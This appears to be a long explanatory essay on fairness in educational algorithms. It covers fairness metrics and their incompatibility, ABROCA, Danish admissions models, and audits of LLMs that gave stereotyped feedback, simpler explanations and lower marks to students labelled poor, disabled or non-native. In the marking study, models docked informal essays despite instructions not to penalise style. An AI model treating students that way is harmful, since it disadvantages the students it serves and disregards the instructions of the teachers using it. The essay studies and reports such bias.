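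Statistical parity means flagging the same share of each group. If $D=1$ stands for a flag and $G$ for the group, it requires $P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b)$. This tool fails because it flags 12% of one group and 24% of the other. Statistical parity expresses the idea that members of both groups have the same claim to whatever the flag brings, regardless of their outcomes. That makes most sense for someone who thinks the difference in dropout rates is a product of injustice and doesn't want a tool to build on it. The drawback is that the tool must ignore a real difference in who needs help.

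Equalised odds requires a tool to make errors at the same rate in each group among people with the same outcome. If $Y=1$ stands for dropping out, it requires $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=b)$, both for dropouts ($y=1$) and for stayers ($y=0$). A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the people for whom $Y=1$. The tool achieves equal opportunity, because it finds 60% of dropouts in each group, but not equalised odds, because stayers in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A. These measures express an idea of desert or merit, in which only the outcome can justify treating two students differently. Kuppler and colleagues argue that such measures suit decisions about who deserves something, and fail when the aim is to help those who have least or to bring everyone up to a minimum.

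Calibration means that a score means the same thing for everyone. It requires that, among students with a risk score of $s$, the same share drops out in each group, or $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b)$. Predictive parity is the version for a yes-or-no flag and requires equal PPV across groups. The tool meets this requirement, since half its flags are right in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a score of 50% could mean a higher risk for one group than for the other, which would give anyone using the scores a reason to treat students with the same score differently according to their group.

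A tool can achieve predictive parity while sending nearly all the help to men. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course in which 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A tool that flags every man has a PPV of 25% for men. If it also flags a few women, chosen so badly that only a quarter of them drop out, its PPV for women is 25% too.

Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, on the principle that similar students should get similar treatment. For any two students $x$ and $x'$, the difference between their predictions should be no greater than the distance between them:

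$$D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

Experts have to choose the distance $d$, which measures how alike two students are, and most of the moral argument is about that choice. If $d$ depends only on exam grades, two students with equal grades count as alike even if one of them earned those grades while working nights. A related idea, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction about a student would have been the same if the student had belonged to the other group. Checking this requires a causal model of what else would have been different, which is hard to establish from school records.

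### Why a tool can't pass every test

The gap in false-positive rates in the table is forced by the other numbers. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that for any group with a base rate $p$, meaning the share of its members who really drop out,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Correctly flagged dropouts make up a share $p \times TPR$ of the group, and for each of them there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong flags. The false-positive rate is the share of students wrongly flagged divided by the share who stay, $1-p$. With PPV at 0.5 and TPR at 0.6, there is one wrong flag for each correct one, so a base rate of 10% gives a false-positive rate of $0.1 \times 0.6 / 0.9$, or about 6.7%, and a base rate of 20% gives $0.2 \times 0.6 / 0.8$, or 15%.

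A developer who wants equal false-positive rates therefore has to give up something else. If a tool found 60% of dropouts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of stayers in both groups, 50% of its flags would be correct in group A and 69% in group B. Statistical parity is even more demanding. For the tool to flag 12% of students and still find 60% of dropouts in each group, all of its flags in group B would have to be correct, while half of those in group A would be wrong.

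Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered calibration, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

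Better prediction eases the conflict. If 90% of the flags were right, the false-positive rates would be 0.7% and 1.7%, which few people would protest. But it is hard to predict how students' lives will go, and no formula can make up for missing information.

Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, and Chouldechova showed that this difference meant any tool with predictive parity would have had unequal error rates. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

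In the dropout example, the choice between measures depends heavily on what a flag leads to. If it brings a free tutor, a wrong flag does little harm, and the students with a complaint are the 40 dropouts in group A and 80 in group B whom the tool missed. Equal opportunity is then a reasonable test. If a flag puts a student on academic probation, or leads teachers to expect less of them, the students with a complaint are the 120 in group B who were wrongly flagged, and equal false-positive rates matter more. The formulas are the same in both cases, and Baumann and colleagues therefore criticise the standard measures for comparing decisions rather than their effects on people.

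Requiring equal error rates is open to a serious objection. Kizilcec and Lee report an argument by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel that error rates can differ because risk is distributed differently in the two groups, without any flaw in the algorithm. Equalising them usually means using a different cut-off for each group, so two students with the same predicted risk are treated differently, which violates the principle of individual fairness. One can reply that wrongly putting a student on probation does the same harm even when the groups' different base rates explain the unequal errors. The school may also be partly responsible for those base rates.

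Real student data can produce the same conflicts. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared six models on seven fairness measures. Its data included records of 20,798 American law students, which the models used to predict who would pass the bar exam. Naive Bayes, a common model, had the smallest racial gap in PPV, at 1.3 percentage points, but the largest gap in predicted pass rates, at 52.5 points. A buyer could truthfully advertise it as the fairest of the six by the first measure, even though it was the least fair by the second.

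AdaFair, a model designed for fairness, had a gap of zero on five of the seven measures, and Le Quy and colleagues rate it best for fairness on these data. Its accuracy was 89%, but its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for students who pass and students who fail, was 50%. A model that predicted that everybody passes would get the same figures. It would treat the races identically, but it could not identify the students who need help.

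### The same argument in the 1970s

American test researchers had reached this impasse forty years earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, people wanted to know whether college entrance tests discriminated against black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces what followed.

In 1966 Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if predictions from it are consistently wrong for that group. Suppose a college uses a single line to predict grades from test scores. If black students regularly earn better grades than the line predicts, the test is biased against them. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades, which suggests it was not biased against them. But Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may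 be more biased than the test. Any measure that treats a recorded outcome as the truth, including equalised odds and calibration, has this weakness.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how a college uses a test. By his criterion, the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. The dropout tool meets the equivalent condition, since it flags 120 students in group A, where 100 drop out, and 240 in group B, where 200 do. The same year Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group membership is unrelated to success. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016.

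By 1976 researchers had defined equal opportunity, predictive parity and equalised odds under other names, but work on such criteria then largely stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973, later wrote that there were "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". Some of the researchers had concluded that each criterion reflected a set of values, and that they couldn't use statistics to choose between the criteria. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen wanted colleges to state how much they valued equal opportunity and then maximise the expected total benefit. Baumann and others now propose a similar approach.

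A narrower method survived and is still in use. Differential item functioning looks for bias in single questions. A question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, G=a) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, G=b)$$

In practice, test designers usually use the total score as a proxy for ability. If girls and boys with the same total score do equally well on every algebra question except one about cricket, the designers can review that question and perhaps drop it. The method succeeded partly because it is much less demanding. It can't detect a bias that affects the whole test, because the total score would have the same bias.

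### ABROCA and the problem of small samples

The measures above mostly depend on where a school sets the cut-off for a flag. Le Quy and colleagues found that moving the pass mark in a Portuguese dataset changed all the measures they tested, making a model look fairer on some and less fair on others. ABROCA, which Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker introduced in 2019, avoids choosing a cut-off. It uses the ROC curve, which shows the true-positive rate a model achieves at every possible false-positive rate. ABROCA is the area between the curves for two groups:

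$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| ROC_a(t) - ROC_b(t) \right| \, dt$$

where $t$ is the false-positive rate. A value of 0 means identical curves. The usual summary of a single curve is the area under it, or AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random student who has the outcome above a random student who doesn't. Two groups can have the same AUC even if the model serves one better at low cut-offs and the other better at high ones. ABROCA picks this up, because the absolute value stops the differences from cancelling out.

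ABROCA expresses the same idea of justice as equalised odds, because both allow a model to distinguish between groups only as far as their outcomes differ. ABROCA doesn't show which group the model works less well for, and it counts differences at cut-offs that no school would use.

The absolute value also causes a statistical problem. Chance differences between the curves can only add to the area, so ABROCA tends to be above zero even if a model performs identically for both groups. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups (AUC 0.8). The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The distribution also had a long tail of high values, and this skew got worse when one group was much smaller or the outcome was rare, two conditions that often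 occur together in dropout data about a minority.

One of the datasets on which Le Quy and colleagues measured ABROCA had 131 students from Indian colleges, about 40 of whom were in the test data. ABROCA ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 across the six models. With so few students, it is impossible to say how much of that range reflects differences between the models.

A real difference between groups is just as easy to miss. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a test of whether an ABROCA value is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled values exceed the real one. With 1,000 students in the test data, split evenly, it detected a real difference at least 80% of the time only if the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference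 of 0.05, even 2,000 students weren't enough. Imbalanced groups or outcomes reduced the power further. Many studies in the field use test sets of this size, so a finding of no significant bias may only mean that the study was too small.

### Several measures, one decision

*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) applies several fairness measures to Danish university admissions, where the stakes are high. Applicants choose a particular subject at a particular university. Most get in on their school grades, while some opt for a second route in which staff assess them. The researchers trained models to predict who would finish their degree, using data on about 377,000 students admitted between 2006 and 2016, and tested the models on about 47,000 students admitted in 2017.

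Denmark had decided to cut university places by about 10%, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what would have happened if each programme had turned away its lowest-ranked tenth. Of the 4,025 students whom the existing rankings would have excluded, 57% went on to graduate, compared with 47% of those whom a simple statistical model would have excluded. The model would have kept 377 more future graduates, and they estimate that this would bring the government an extra $86 million a year. It would still have turned away about 1,900 people who graduated. The study does not cover applicants whom the universities had already rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have graduated.

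The study checked fairness by sex, immigrant background and parents' socioeconomic status. It found no significant failure of calibration in any model, so a given score appeared to mean much the same for every group. But nearly all the models failed both statistical parity and equalised odds. The differences generally went against historically disadvantaged groups, although the differences by sex went against men. The incompatibility results predict that models which pass calibration will fail the other two tests if completion rates differ between groups. The calibration test was also somewhat less sensitive than the others, because it split students into five bands and applied a stricter threshold in each.

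Those tests need scores, but the existing system produces only rankings. To compare it with the models, Nielsen and colleagues therefore used ABROCA, which works with rankings. Most of the models were about as fair as the existing system by this measure, and one kind of neural network, an LSTM, was somewhat fairer. They calculated ABROCA separately for each programme and averaged the results, so chance has probably inflated the values for small programmes. The comparison is more reliable than the values, because each method ranked the same students.

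People who accept all of these figures could still endorse the models if they care most about calibration, or reject them if they care most about equalised odds. Ranking applicants by their chance of finishing also already assumes that places should go to those most likely to finish, and none of the measures tests that assumption. Kuppler and colleagues argue that designers should keep predicting separate from deciding who gets what. A prioritarian could accept all the Danish predictions and still give the last place to an applicant from a poor family with a 60% chance of graduating, ahead of one with an 85% chance and several other good options.

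## Do AI systems treat groups of students differently?

Researchers check this in two main ways. For predictive systems, they run the model on real students' records and compare its errors between groups. For LLMs, they usually submit the same piece of work several times, changing only the description of the student, and compare the replies. Both methods have found differences, though many are small and some disappear when researchers measure them another way. Differences appear more consistently by income, disability and language than by race or gender.

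### Predicting the next answer

Most fairness studies of knowledge tracing have covered the Bayesian version, but many newer tutors use neural networks. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited four of these networks, called DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT. AKT learns how hard each question is, while the other three use only the skill that a question tests.

The larger dataset came from Eedi, a maths platform, and contained 15.9 million multiple-choice answers from 118,971 students. The smaller one, OULAD, contained about 167,000 assignment marks from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

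On Eedi, all four models predicted less well for pupils whose records showed eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, a common British proxy for poverty. ABROCA was 0.018 for three of the models and 0.023 for AKT. Small samples can't explain this gap, because the test data held over 250,000 answers from 1,702 of these pupils, and 200 random reshuffles of the labels never produced a value as large. The gap between boys and girls was at most 0.004. On OULAD the pattern reversed, with a gender gap of 0.015 to 0.019 and no detectable gap between students from poorer and better-off areas.

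Even that result depended on the cut-off for a right answer. OULAD assignments get a mark out of 100, so the researchers had to set one, and they chose 70. When they tried the official pass mark of 40, a gap by area deprivation also appeared. At 60, the gender gap was no longer significant.

An ABROCA of 0.02 is small. On Eedi it accompanied a difference in AUC of about two points, so a model might rank a right answer above a wrong one 77 times in 100 for most pupils and 75 times in 100 for poorer ones. Nobody would notice this in a single prediction, but it would matter if the model kept making errors in the same direction, so that a tutor held a pupil back for weeks on something she could already do.

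More worryingly, when Dang and colleagues treated every prediction above 50% as "will get it right", the larger of the two gaps in error rates between poorer pupils and the rest was about 9 percentage points. ABROCA can be low despite this gap because it compares the groups at equal false-positive rates, whereas a real tutor applies one cut-off to everyone. The poorer pupils got 53% of questions right and the others 60%, so the same cut-off falls at a different point on each group's ROC curve. To find out how a tutor will affect its pupils, a school should ask for the error rates at the cut-off the tutor uses.

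The gap also varies by topic. For AKT, Dang and colleagues calculated ABROCA separately for 195 skills. The median was 0.029, compared with the 0.018 expected by chance with samples of that size. The worst skill had an ABROCA of 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. Up to 39 skills had a gap that chance was unlikely to explain, though the test for single skills was somewhat too lenient. A tutor could therefore look nearly fair on average but still predict badly for poorer pupils during the few weeks a class spends on one topic.

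AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, and it had the largest gap by poverty. When Dang and colleagues removed the part that learns each question's difficulty, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, so that part accounts for both the extra accuracy and the extra gap. Accuracy rose by about four points while the gap in AUC widened by half a point, so poorer pupils very probably got better predictions from AKT too, though their predictions improved less than other pupils' did. The paper's conclusion that the upgrade does some harm to disadvantaged pupils therefore seems too strong. Going back to an older model, one of the remedies it suggests, would be levelling down.

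They also tried two standard corrections. Reweighting makes under-represented combinations, such as right answers from poorer pupils, count for more in training. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict a student's group from the first network's internal state, and trains the first network to make that prediction harder. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, except on OULAD, where adversarial training cut AKT's gender gap to 0.004. It also cut AKT's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711, which would make it a much worse tutor for all students.

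The corrections may have failed because there was little information about students' groups to remove. At full strength, the second network predicted a student's group only slightly better than chance, so the gap probably has another source, such as noisier records for some students. Dang and colleagues did not test separate cut-offs for each group or whether the gaps harm students.

### Feedback on identical essays

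Telling an LLM who a student is can change what it writes. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment, as a middle-school English teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and asked again.

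The comments changed in ways that fit stereotypes. Essays labelled as written by English language learners got more spelling and grammar corrections and fewer comments on argument and evidence. For essays with a learning-disability label, the models suggested shorter and easier sentences. Essays with a "Black" label got more praise ("Your personal story is powerful!") and more invitations to write about identity, while the same essays with a "White" label got more requests for evidence. Labels for Hispanic, Asian, female and unmotivated students also brought more praise and less criticism than the comparison labels.

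To measure the change, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each label, then counted how often those words appeared. Words on the "Black" list rose from 1.0% of the counted words to 2.9% with the label, and those on the English-learner list rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Only the size of these increases is informative, because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback, which made some increase almost guaranteed. A "White" label also raised the use of words on the "Black" list by a third, so apparently any mention of race makes these models write more about identity.

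It is less clear that the students would have been worse off. A pupil who hears that her story is powerful, but not that her main claim lacks support, misses useful criticism. But some pupils with a learning disability would welcome advice to write shorter sentences. The study counted words but did not include teachers' ratings of the comments or test whether pupils could use them to improve an essay.

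Few teachers would type "The student is Asian" before asking for feedback, but Tan and colleagues argue that software connected to a school's records could pass such labels on automatically, and that models can pick up clues from names. When they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same patterns appeared but were weaker and less consistent.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, swapped gendered words in 600 student essays, such as "he" for "she" or "mother" for "father", and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed. They also resubmitted some essays unchanged to see how much the feedback varied anyway. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model built on Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. In all six, replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback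 more than the reverse. When the researchers instead stated the student's gender in the prompt, it affected feedback only from the GPT and Llama models.

Feedback tended to leave more choices to the writer when the cues were male and to be more directive when they were female. But the distance measure can't show which comments were better, and swapping words changes what an essay is about. For example, one pupil argued that driverless cars would let a woman who was late for work fix her hair on the way. If the woman were changed to a man, a sensible teacher might comment differently too.

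### Tutoring and explanations

A conversation gives a tutor more chances to treat students differently. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five LLM tutors teach maths, physics and chemistry to a simulated student, another LLM instructed to act as a struggling and unmotivated teenager. Before each conversation, the tutor received one of nine facts about the student: female or male, native-born or immigrant, a first language of English or something else, or a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The simulated student did not receive this fact, so any adaptation by the tutor was a response to the label rather than to the student's behaviour.

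An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored every turn on whether the tutor addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to do, and corrected errors gently. Four counts covered the whole conversation, including the number of turns and how often the tutor asked a question. The judge agreed well with three human annotators on a sample of 180 turns, but it sometimes credited a tutor for asking a question that the tutor then answered itself.

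Zhao and colleagues report differences as a number $r$, which is 0 if neither group got more of a behaviour and 1 if every difference ran the same way. An $r$ of 0.1, which they treat as the smallest that matters, corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. The largest gap was 0.28, or about 64 to 36, between students with different first languages in physics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. GPT-5-mini reached 0.21 on the same comparison. Gaps by gender and family income were mostly smaller.

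Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the weakest tutor, had a gap above 0.1 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and student characteristic. Qwen2.5-7B did so in seven. The fifth tutor, TutorRL-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in how to teach. That training roughly halved the gap in the tone of corrections in physics, from 0.29 to 0.16, but doubled the gap by first language in maths, from 0.07 to 0.14.

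These are absolute values, so, like ABROCA, they don't show which group did better, and chance inflates them. GPT-5-mini taught only 150 physics questions per group. If half of those were ties, a tutor that ignored the label would still get an average $r$ of about 0.09 by chance. Results near 0.1 for that model are therefore weak evidence of a difference, while DeepSeek's 0.28, from 500 questions, is much harder to attribute to chance.

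Names also had some effect. When the tutor got only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon), Llama 3.1 8B, which had seemed even-handed, reached 0.21 in one comparison. The conversation-level counts changed less. Testing a tutor only with explicit labels could therefore give the wrong answer about which model is safest.

For *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. The Indian profiles combined caste, income, disability, gender, location, type of college, school board and language of schooling, and the American ones combined race with a similar set of other attributes. The researchers then had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 32B choose a difficulty level for each student and explain maths and science problems to them.

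Income had the most widespread effect. In every model and both countries, profiles of richer students got harder material, by 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. In most models, profiles that mentioned a disability got simpler explanations, although GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite on the Indian profiles. Profiles that mentioned schooling in Hindi or a regional language got simpler explanations than English-medium profiles. Caste and race mostly made no significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. One exception was GPT-4o, which gave one group of Hispanic profiles simpler maths explanations than it gave white profiles.

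This agrees with *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), which covered nine models and over 17,000 explanations. It found the most bias by income and disability and the least by sex and race. This may be because developers have worked hardest on the forms of bias that people test for most often, but neither study shows this.

The income effect looks different when expressed in school grade levels, which Gupta and colleagues calculated from the length of words and sentences. On Indian entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations at grade 11.1 for high-income students and 10.7 for low-income ones, a difference of roughly one or two words per sentence. Gaps grew when disadvantages combined, reaching 2.55 grades between the most and least privileged profiles. A gap that large would be easy to notice, but the estimate rests on few profiles, because the 100 Indian ones had to represent 5,184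 possible combinations.

Grade level is also a poor measure of a good explanation. In one example, Qwen explained a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor at grade 18.7 to a wealthy student at an elite college, and at grade 8.4 to a poor, disabled student from a rural area. Both explanations find the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, which doesn't work for alternating current (the answer is about 173 volts). The simpler explanation also spent much of its limited length on definitions, while the harder one got as far as the phase angle that the question asked for. The second student got worse teaching mainly because the explanation left out the solution, not because it used short words.

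### Advice about a student's future

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the role of an experienced school counsellor. The researchers wrote 900 short cases about matters such as college advice, places on gifted programmes and discipline. Each case had 15 versions, one about "a student" and 14 that added a race and gender, a social class or an immigrant background. The models gave 243,000 multiple-choice answers, which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 4 without needing an LLM judge.

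Social class mattered most. When the case described the student only by a label, advice on what to do after graduation was 0.59 points less ambitious for a low-income student than for "a student", and 0.39 points more ambitious for an affluent one. A counsellor who recommends less ambitious plans to poorer students because they are less likely to go to university helps to keep their attendance low, even if the forecast is realistic.

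Labels affected scores less when the models had more detail about the student. The average difference from the unlabelled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions such as "hardworking and engaged", and 0.07 with grades and attendance figures. For social class, the difference fell from 0.31 with only a label to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. This is probably the most useful finding in any of these audits, because a school can act on it without retraining a model. But it didn't hold for every model. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 still scored labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when given average grades and attendance.

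Simple prejudice doesn't explain all the results. When the model was given only the label, it gave Black female students more favourable college advice than the unlabelled student. When a case described a student as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", nearly every label raised the score, which may mean that any background information made the models more lenient. Of 756 comparisons, 111 were significant after a correction that should keep false discoveries to about one in twenty of those results, so most of the 111 are probably real.

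The models also differed. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 labels (working-class), while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, was close to the average. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students. The other two models were DeepSeek Chat v3.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5. These five are the most recent models in any of the audits described here, but companies have since released newer ones. Since results differed even between two models from one company, they are unlikely to hold for the next generation, so a school would have to test the model it plans to use. The researchers have published their cases and code, which makes this fairly easy.

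### Marks

Bias in marking would have the most direct consequences, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed only the style of the answers and gave no information about the student. They wrote 60 good answers in formal English, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in slang, and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two models marked them out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

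The essays lost marks anyway.

| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Maths and programming answers lost almost nothing. A pupil could write "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and still get the marks. The only significant loss was 0.40, for non-native phrasing when Qwen marked maths.

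Twenty essays per condition is a small sample, and the researchers wrote all of them. They also had one human score per question, not one per version, so we don't know whether a teacher would have found the slangy essays equally well argued. Style is harder to separate from content in an essay than in an equation. Still, a teacher who asks for marks on content alone should get them, and a loss of nearly two marks out of ten suggests that an instruction in the prompt isn't enough to ensure this.

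Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, reports that ChatGPT gave a child's story 1 out of 2 when the prompt called the writer "White", and 0 when it said "Black". This single pair of answers doesn't show that race caused the difference, because ChatGPT can give the same work different marks on different occasions. That variation is still a good reason to distrust the mark, since, as Hardy points out, a teacher may well ask only once.

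Several studies of marking have found little or no bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested systems that score French essays and found no bias by gender, language of use or type of task, apart from small effects on essays where the human raters had disagreed. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, from the tutoring nonprofit UPchieve, compared LLM scores with standardised test scores across racial groups and found no significant bias. UPchieve still doubts that the models are safe, because their scores were unreliable and changed with the wording of the prompt. Such noise also makes a real bias harder to detect.

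Bias can also favour a group. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a GPT model trained for marking was more lenient than human raters, especially towards native speakers of German. Using such a model to mark a language certificate exam would be unfair to candidates with other first languages.

### Are teachers any fairer?

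The alternative to an AI system is usually a busy teacher, and teachers have biases too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white ones, gave minority students too much praise and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, also notes that teachers can soften their criticism for students from certain backgrounds. The models' feedback on essays follows much the same pattern, which they may have learned from human writing.

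Adamczyk and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on teachers. The models expected less of poor students and more of Asian ones, as teachers did, but they did not underrate Black students in college advice, as teachers in that research had. The comparison is indirect because no teachers answered the same 900 cases. The essay studies also didn't have teachers comment on the same labelled essays. We therefore can't tell whether replacing a teacher's judgement with a model's would increase or reduce bias overall.

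A prejudiced teacher affects a few classes a year, and those pupils may have a fairer teacher the next year, whereas one model could give thousands of schools the same slanted advice. But bias is easier to find in a model, because researchers can test it with 40,500 questions, which they could not do with a teacher.

### Which student data should a system receive?

Suppose the school with the algebra tutor can connect it to pupil records containing past answers, attendance, names, home languages, free-school-meal eligibility and notes on disabilities. These audits suggest being selective about which data to share, though suppliers may want all of it because more data sounds like better personalisation.

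Past answers are the easiest data to justify giving the tutor, because it can't adapt without them. The counselling study also suggests that specific evidence about a student's work leaves less room for stereotypes. The tutor probably shouldn't be told whether a pupil is eligible for free school meals. If nobody can say what it should do differently for a poor pupil who gives the same answers as a rich one, it can only use that label to guess at ability.

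Home language and disability are harder, because some pupils do need something different. Tan and colleagues argue that ignoring such needs can be worse than responding to them, and that designers should specify the response. One way is to give the tutor an instruction, such as "Show key terms in Urdu as well as English", instead of a category, such as "English language learner". The category leaves the response up to the tutor, which in the essay study meant more spelling corrections and less discussion of the argument. The school can also check whether the tutor follows an instruction.

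Withholding a label is safer than including it and telling the model to ignore it, because such instructions helped little in the marking study. A school can easily replace names with random codes, but a pupil's way of writing can still give clues, and it can't be removed because it is part of the work the tutor has to read. For essays, the school would need to test the system with different styles of writing and have a teacher check any marks that count.

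Someone still has to keep data on which groups students belong to, even if the tutor doesn't receive it. Dang and colleagues could find the gap on Eedi only because some records showed whether students were eligible for free school meals. This information was missing for 71% of students. The school authority could hold such data separately and use it to audit the tutor's results without passing it to the supplier. Deleting it for privacy would leave some unfairness undetected.

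Pupils' circumstances also affect their grades and attendance. An AI system may give two pupils with 72% attendance the same advice, even if one of them missed school to look after a younger brother.

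## Is a system that works equally well for every group just?

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that a school's software could be unjust even if an audit found that it marked, predicted and explained equally well for rich and poor pupils, and for boys and girls. In their view, people who judge software by equal performance assume that it does some good, that it aims at the right target, and that the schooling around it is fair. If any of these assumptions is false, equal performance may only spread a harm evenly or leave an older unfairness in place.

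### What equal performance takes for granted

Madaio and colleagues point out that Kizilcec and Lee, in their account of fairness, openly assume that "the innovation is beneficial in general" and then ask who gets the benefit. One of Madaio and colleagues' counterexamples is software that scans pupils' emails and chats for signs of violence. American schools buy it to prevent shootings, with little evidence that it does. Related language tools have rated social media posts in African American Language as more toxic than posts in mainstream American English. Even if a developer closed that gap, a pupil whose message was wrongly flagged could still end up with a disciplinary record. If the software prevents nothing, making its mistakes equally common in every group only spreads this harm evenly.

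This argument implies that the supplier should show, in a trial, that each group does better with the product than with whatever else the school could have done with the same time and money.

Equal accuracy is also little use if the software measures the wrong thing. Some researchers build systems that judge from video and audio whether a student is bored, confused or frustrated, so that software can steer the student into a state the researchers consider better for learning. Madaio and colleagues doubt that a few labels can capture what a student feels, and they object to designers deciding what a student ought to feel. They object similarly to remote exam proctoring software, which treats unusual behaviour as a sign of cheating. Even if face detection worked equally well on every skin colour, the software could still flag a student with a tic, or a mother who keeps looking away from the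 screen at her baby.

A university could test part of this by checking how many of the students it flagged had cheated, and how often the software flags honest students who are disabled or caring for someone. A defender of fairness measures could reply, rightly it seems, that this is just another comparison of false-positive rates, with better-chosen groups. But error rates don't show whether a school should be managing a child's moods at all.

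The assumption about schooling is the hardest to test. A dropout predictor learns from past students' records, and those records come from unequal schools. Black children in the United States are more than twice as likely as white children to attend a high-poverty school. If students at such schools drop out more often, an accurate predictor will give many Black children higher risk scores, and a college that used the scores to choose applicants would be penalizing them for the schools they attended. Testing the software alone can't reveal this problem, because its predictions are correct. The nearest criterion is whether people use the predictions to reduce inequality. Over several years, extra help should reach the students who have had the least, and gaps in graduation should narrow. A well-made tool could fail this test because nobody funded the help.

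Madaio and colleagues also criticise audits that cover only one characteristic at a time. They draw on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that American anti-discrimination law handled race and sex separately and so missed discrimination specific to Black women. An AI tutor could pass separate checks by race and sex while working poorly for Black girls. Auditors can check combinations of characteristics, but in a school of 150 pupils such a group may have only a handful of members.

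All this shows that equal performance isn't enough for justice, and many people who measure performance across groups would agree. Madaio and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that dropout predictors and similar systems reproduce injustice however accurate they are. This is a claim about the systems' effects, but the paper supports it mostly with history and theory.

### Standing as well as shares

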